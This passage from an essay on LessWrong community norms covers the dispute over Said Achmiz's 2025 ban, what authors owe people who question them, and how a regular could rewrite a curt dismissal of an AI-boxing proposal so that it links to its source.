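A regular who half remembers an argument may ask a chatbot where it came from, but chatbots sometimes invent references or attribute claims to real papers that don't contain them. The newcomer would struggle to spot a mistake, since LessWrong's material is so scattered that an unfamiliar title seems plausible. The regular could catch most of these errors by opening the page and finding the passage before posting the link.

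Old rebuttals are harder to deal with. In a comment on the team's 2023 announcement, an academic who also used LessWrong complained that its essential texts were "spread all over the place", very long, and often incomplete or outdated when read on their own, and that regulars filled in the gaps from years of forum conversation. If so, a newcomer who follows a link to an essay from 2010 may end up refuting a version of the argument that its defenders have since changed. The academic thought that explaining familiar ideas to outsiders would help the community notice such problems. A moderator replied that this was practical only while regulars greatly outnumbered newcomers.

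### The dispute over Said Achmiz

A rule that people must name their sources also entitles others to ask for them, and asking takes less effort than answering. This imbalance was part of the dispute when LessWrong banned Said Achmiz for three years in August 2025. Achmiz often asked authors for definitions and examples, sometimes in very few words. He had built a website for reading the Sequences and worked on GreaterWrong, an alternative way of browsing LessWrong, so he was hardly an outsider.

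Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, guessed that answering a critical comment acceptably takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, a critic who spends half an hour asking questions creates two and a half hours of work for the author. The critic can leave at any time, but if the author doesn't reply, readers may take the silence as an admission. Habryka compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody overloads a website with requests. He did not object to probing questions as such, and noted that people ask them in healthy mathematics departments. But a seminar audience soon loses patience with somebody whose questions all have easy answers, while people on a forum come and go and may never notice the pattern.

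Achmiz disputed that his questions had easy answers. He invited readers to look up all his comments that asked for examples and count how often somebody readily supplied them. That count would be useful, but a low figure could mean that the authors had no examples or that they were tired of being asked. One author who had often defended Achmiz said his comments were generally easy to answer, so the effort of answering varied from person to person.

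The two sides also disagreed about a 2018 thread in which Achmiz doubted that a post's explanation of yeast would enable anyone to make decent cider. Habryka wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much intellectual work there. Achmiz replied that he had gone on to write more than a dozen comments, totalling almost 6,000 words. Davis (2026), in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, added that Habryka had praised one of them at the time as "a great comment". Davis discloses being a friend of Achmiz, but the record supports them on this point. The yeast post's author, who had lost patience in the thread, later wrote in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that the conflict wasn't a major reason for leaving the site. Habryka quoted a passage in which the same author criticised Achmiz's demands for rigour as lacking any sense of proportion.

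Habryka's evidence on whether Achmiz drove authors away was mixed. Duncan Sabien, a well-known author, had said he kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz. Habryka had also named Scott Alexander as a discouraged author, but when Davis checked with Alexander, he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz. Alexander later said he trusted Habryka's recollection of a conversation from around 2019. Habryka maintained that he would have made the same decision if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself.

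The most relevant disagreement is about what an author owes a questioner. Habryka quoted a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that there is "always an obligation" to respond to simple requests for clarification, and that readers should interpret an author who doesn't respond as ignorant. According to Davis, Achmiz explained the same day that the author needn't reply personally, and that someone else could answer or link to an answer elsewhere. Davis also argued that silence is evidence that an author can't answer, whatever the forum's rules are.

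That evidence is weaker when an answer takes more work. Suppose half the regulars who say "people considered this" could find the argument, and 90% of them would post a link if a newcomer asked. The other half can't find it and never reply. If a regular doesn't reply, the chance that they could have found the argument falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the newcomer asks for a full explanation, which takes two hours, and only 20% of the regulars who could write one do so. Silence then lowers the chance that a regular could have answered from 50% to only about 44%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Achmiz's principle is much fairer for a request that takes a minute than for one that takes hours.

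Davis thought the ban was unnecessary because authors with enough karma could already bar Achmiz from commenting on their own posts, and eight users had done so. Achmiz suggested a proper ignore function, separate areas with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka replied that his announcement did contain such rules, including a warning that people who ask a lot of questions, few of which the moderators find valuable, are probably doing more harm than good. He thought authors couldn't just ignore Achmiz, because other readers would still see an unanswered criticism. He also objected that Achmiz had publicly criticised authors who barred him.

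Habryka's point about unequal effort also counts against unsourced dismissals. If a regular spends ten seconds typing a dismissal and a newcomer spends an hour searching for the argument behind it, the ratio is 360 to one, far higher than five to one. A reasonable rule would let the newcomer ask once where the argument is. The regular could either post a link or admit that they don't remember and withdraw the claim that somebody has settled the question, and after that neither would owe the other anything more.

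### One dismissal in four sentences

In the invented exchange, the regular wrote: "People considered boxing years ago. It doesn't work." A better reply would state the objection, link to it, give the assumption it depends on, and explain what would reopen the question. For the link, the regular could use the moderator's 2023 note about an AI that doesn't do anything, which is only a few lines long:

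> Your checker may well stop the system from manipulating anyone, but a machine that only proves theorems won't stop other people from building AIs that do more. A moderator raised the same problem about an AI that does nothing, in [this comment, under "Let's make the AI not do anything"]. I'm assuming that other developers will carry on regardless, and that no proof your system could produce would change what they build. If you can name a theorem that would help make their AIs safe, I'd like to look at your plan again.

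The words in square brackets would be linked. In the second sentence, the regular admits that the moderator was discussing a different proposal, so the newcomer can judge whether the comparison is fair. A regular who couldn't find a source could replace just that sentence with "I don't remember where I first read this."

The newcomer might answer that the system could prove that someone else's more general AI will never harm people. The regular could reply that they don't know how to write "never harm people" as a mathematical statement, and ask the newcomer to try.
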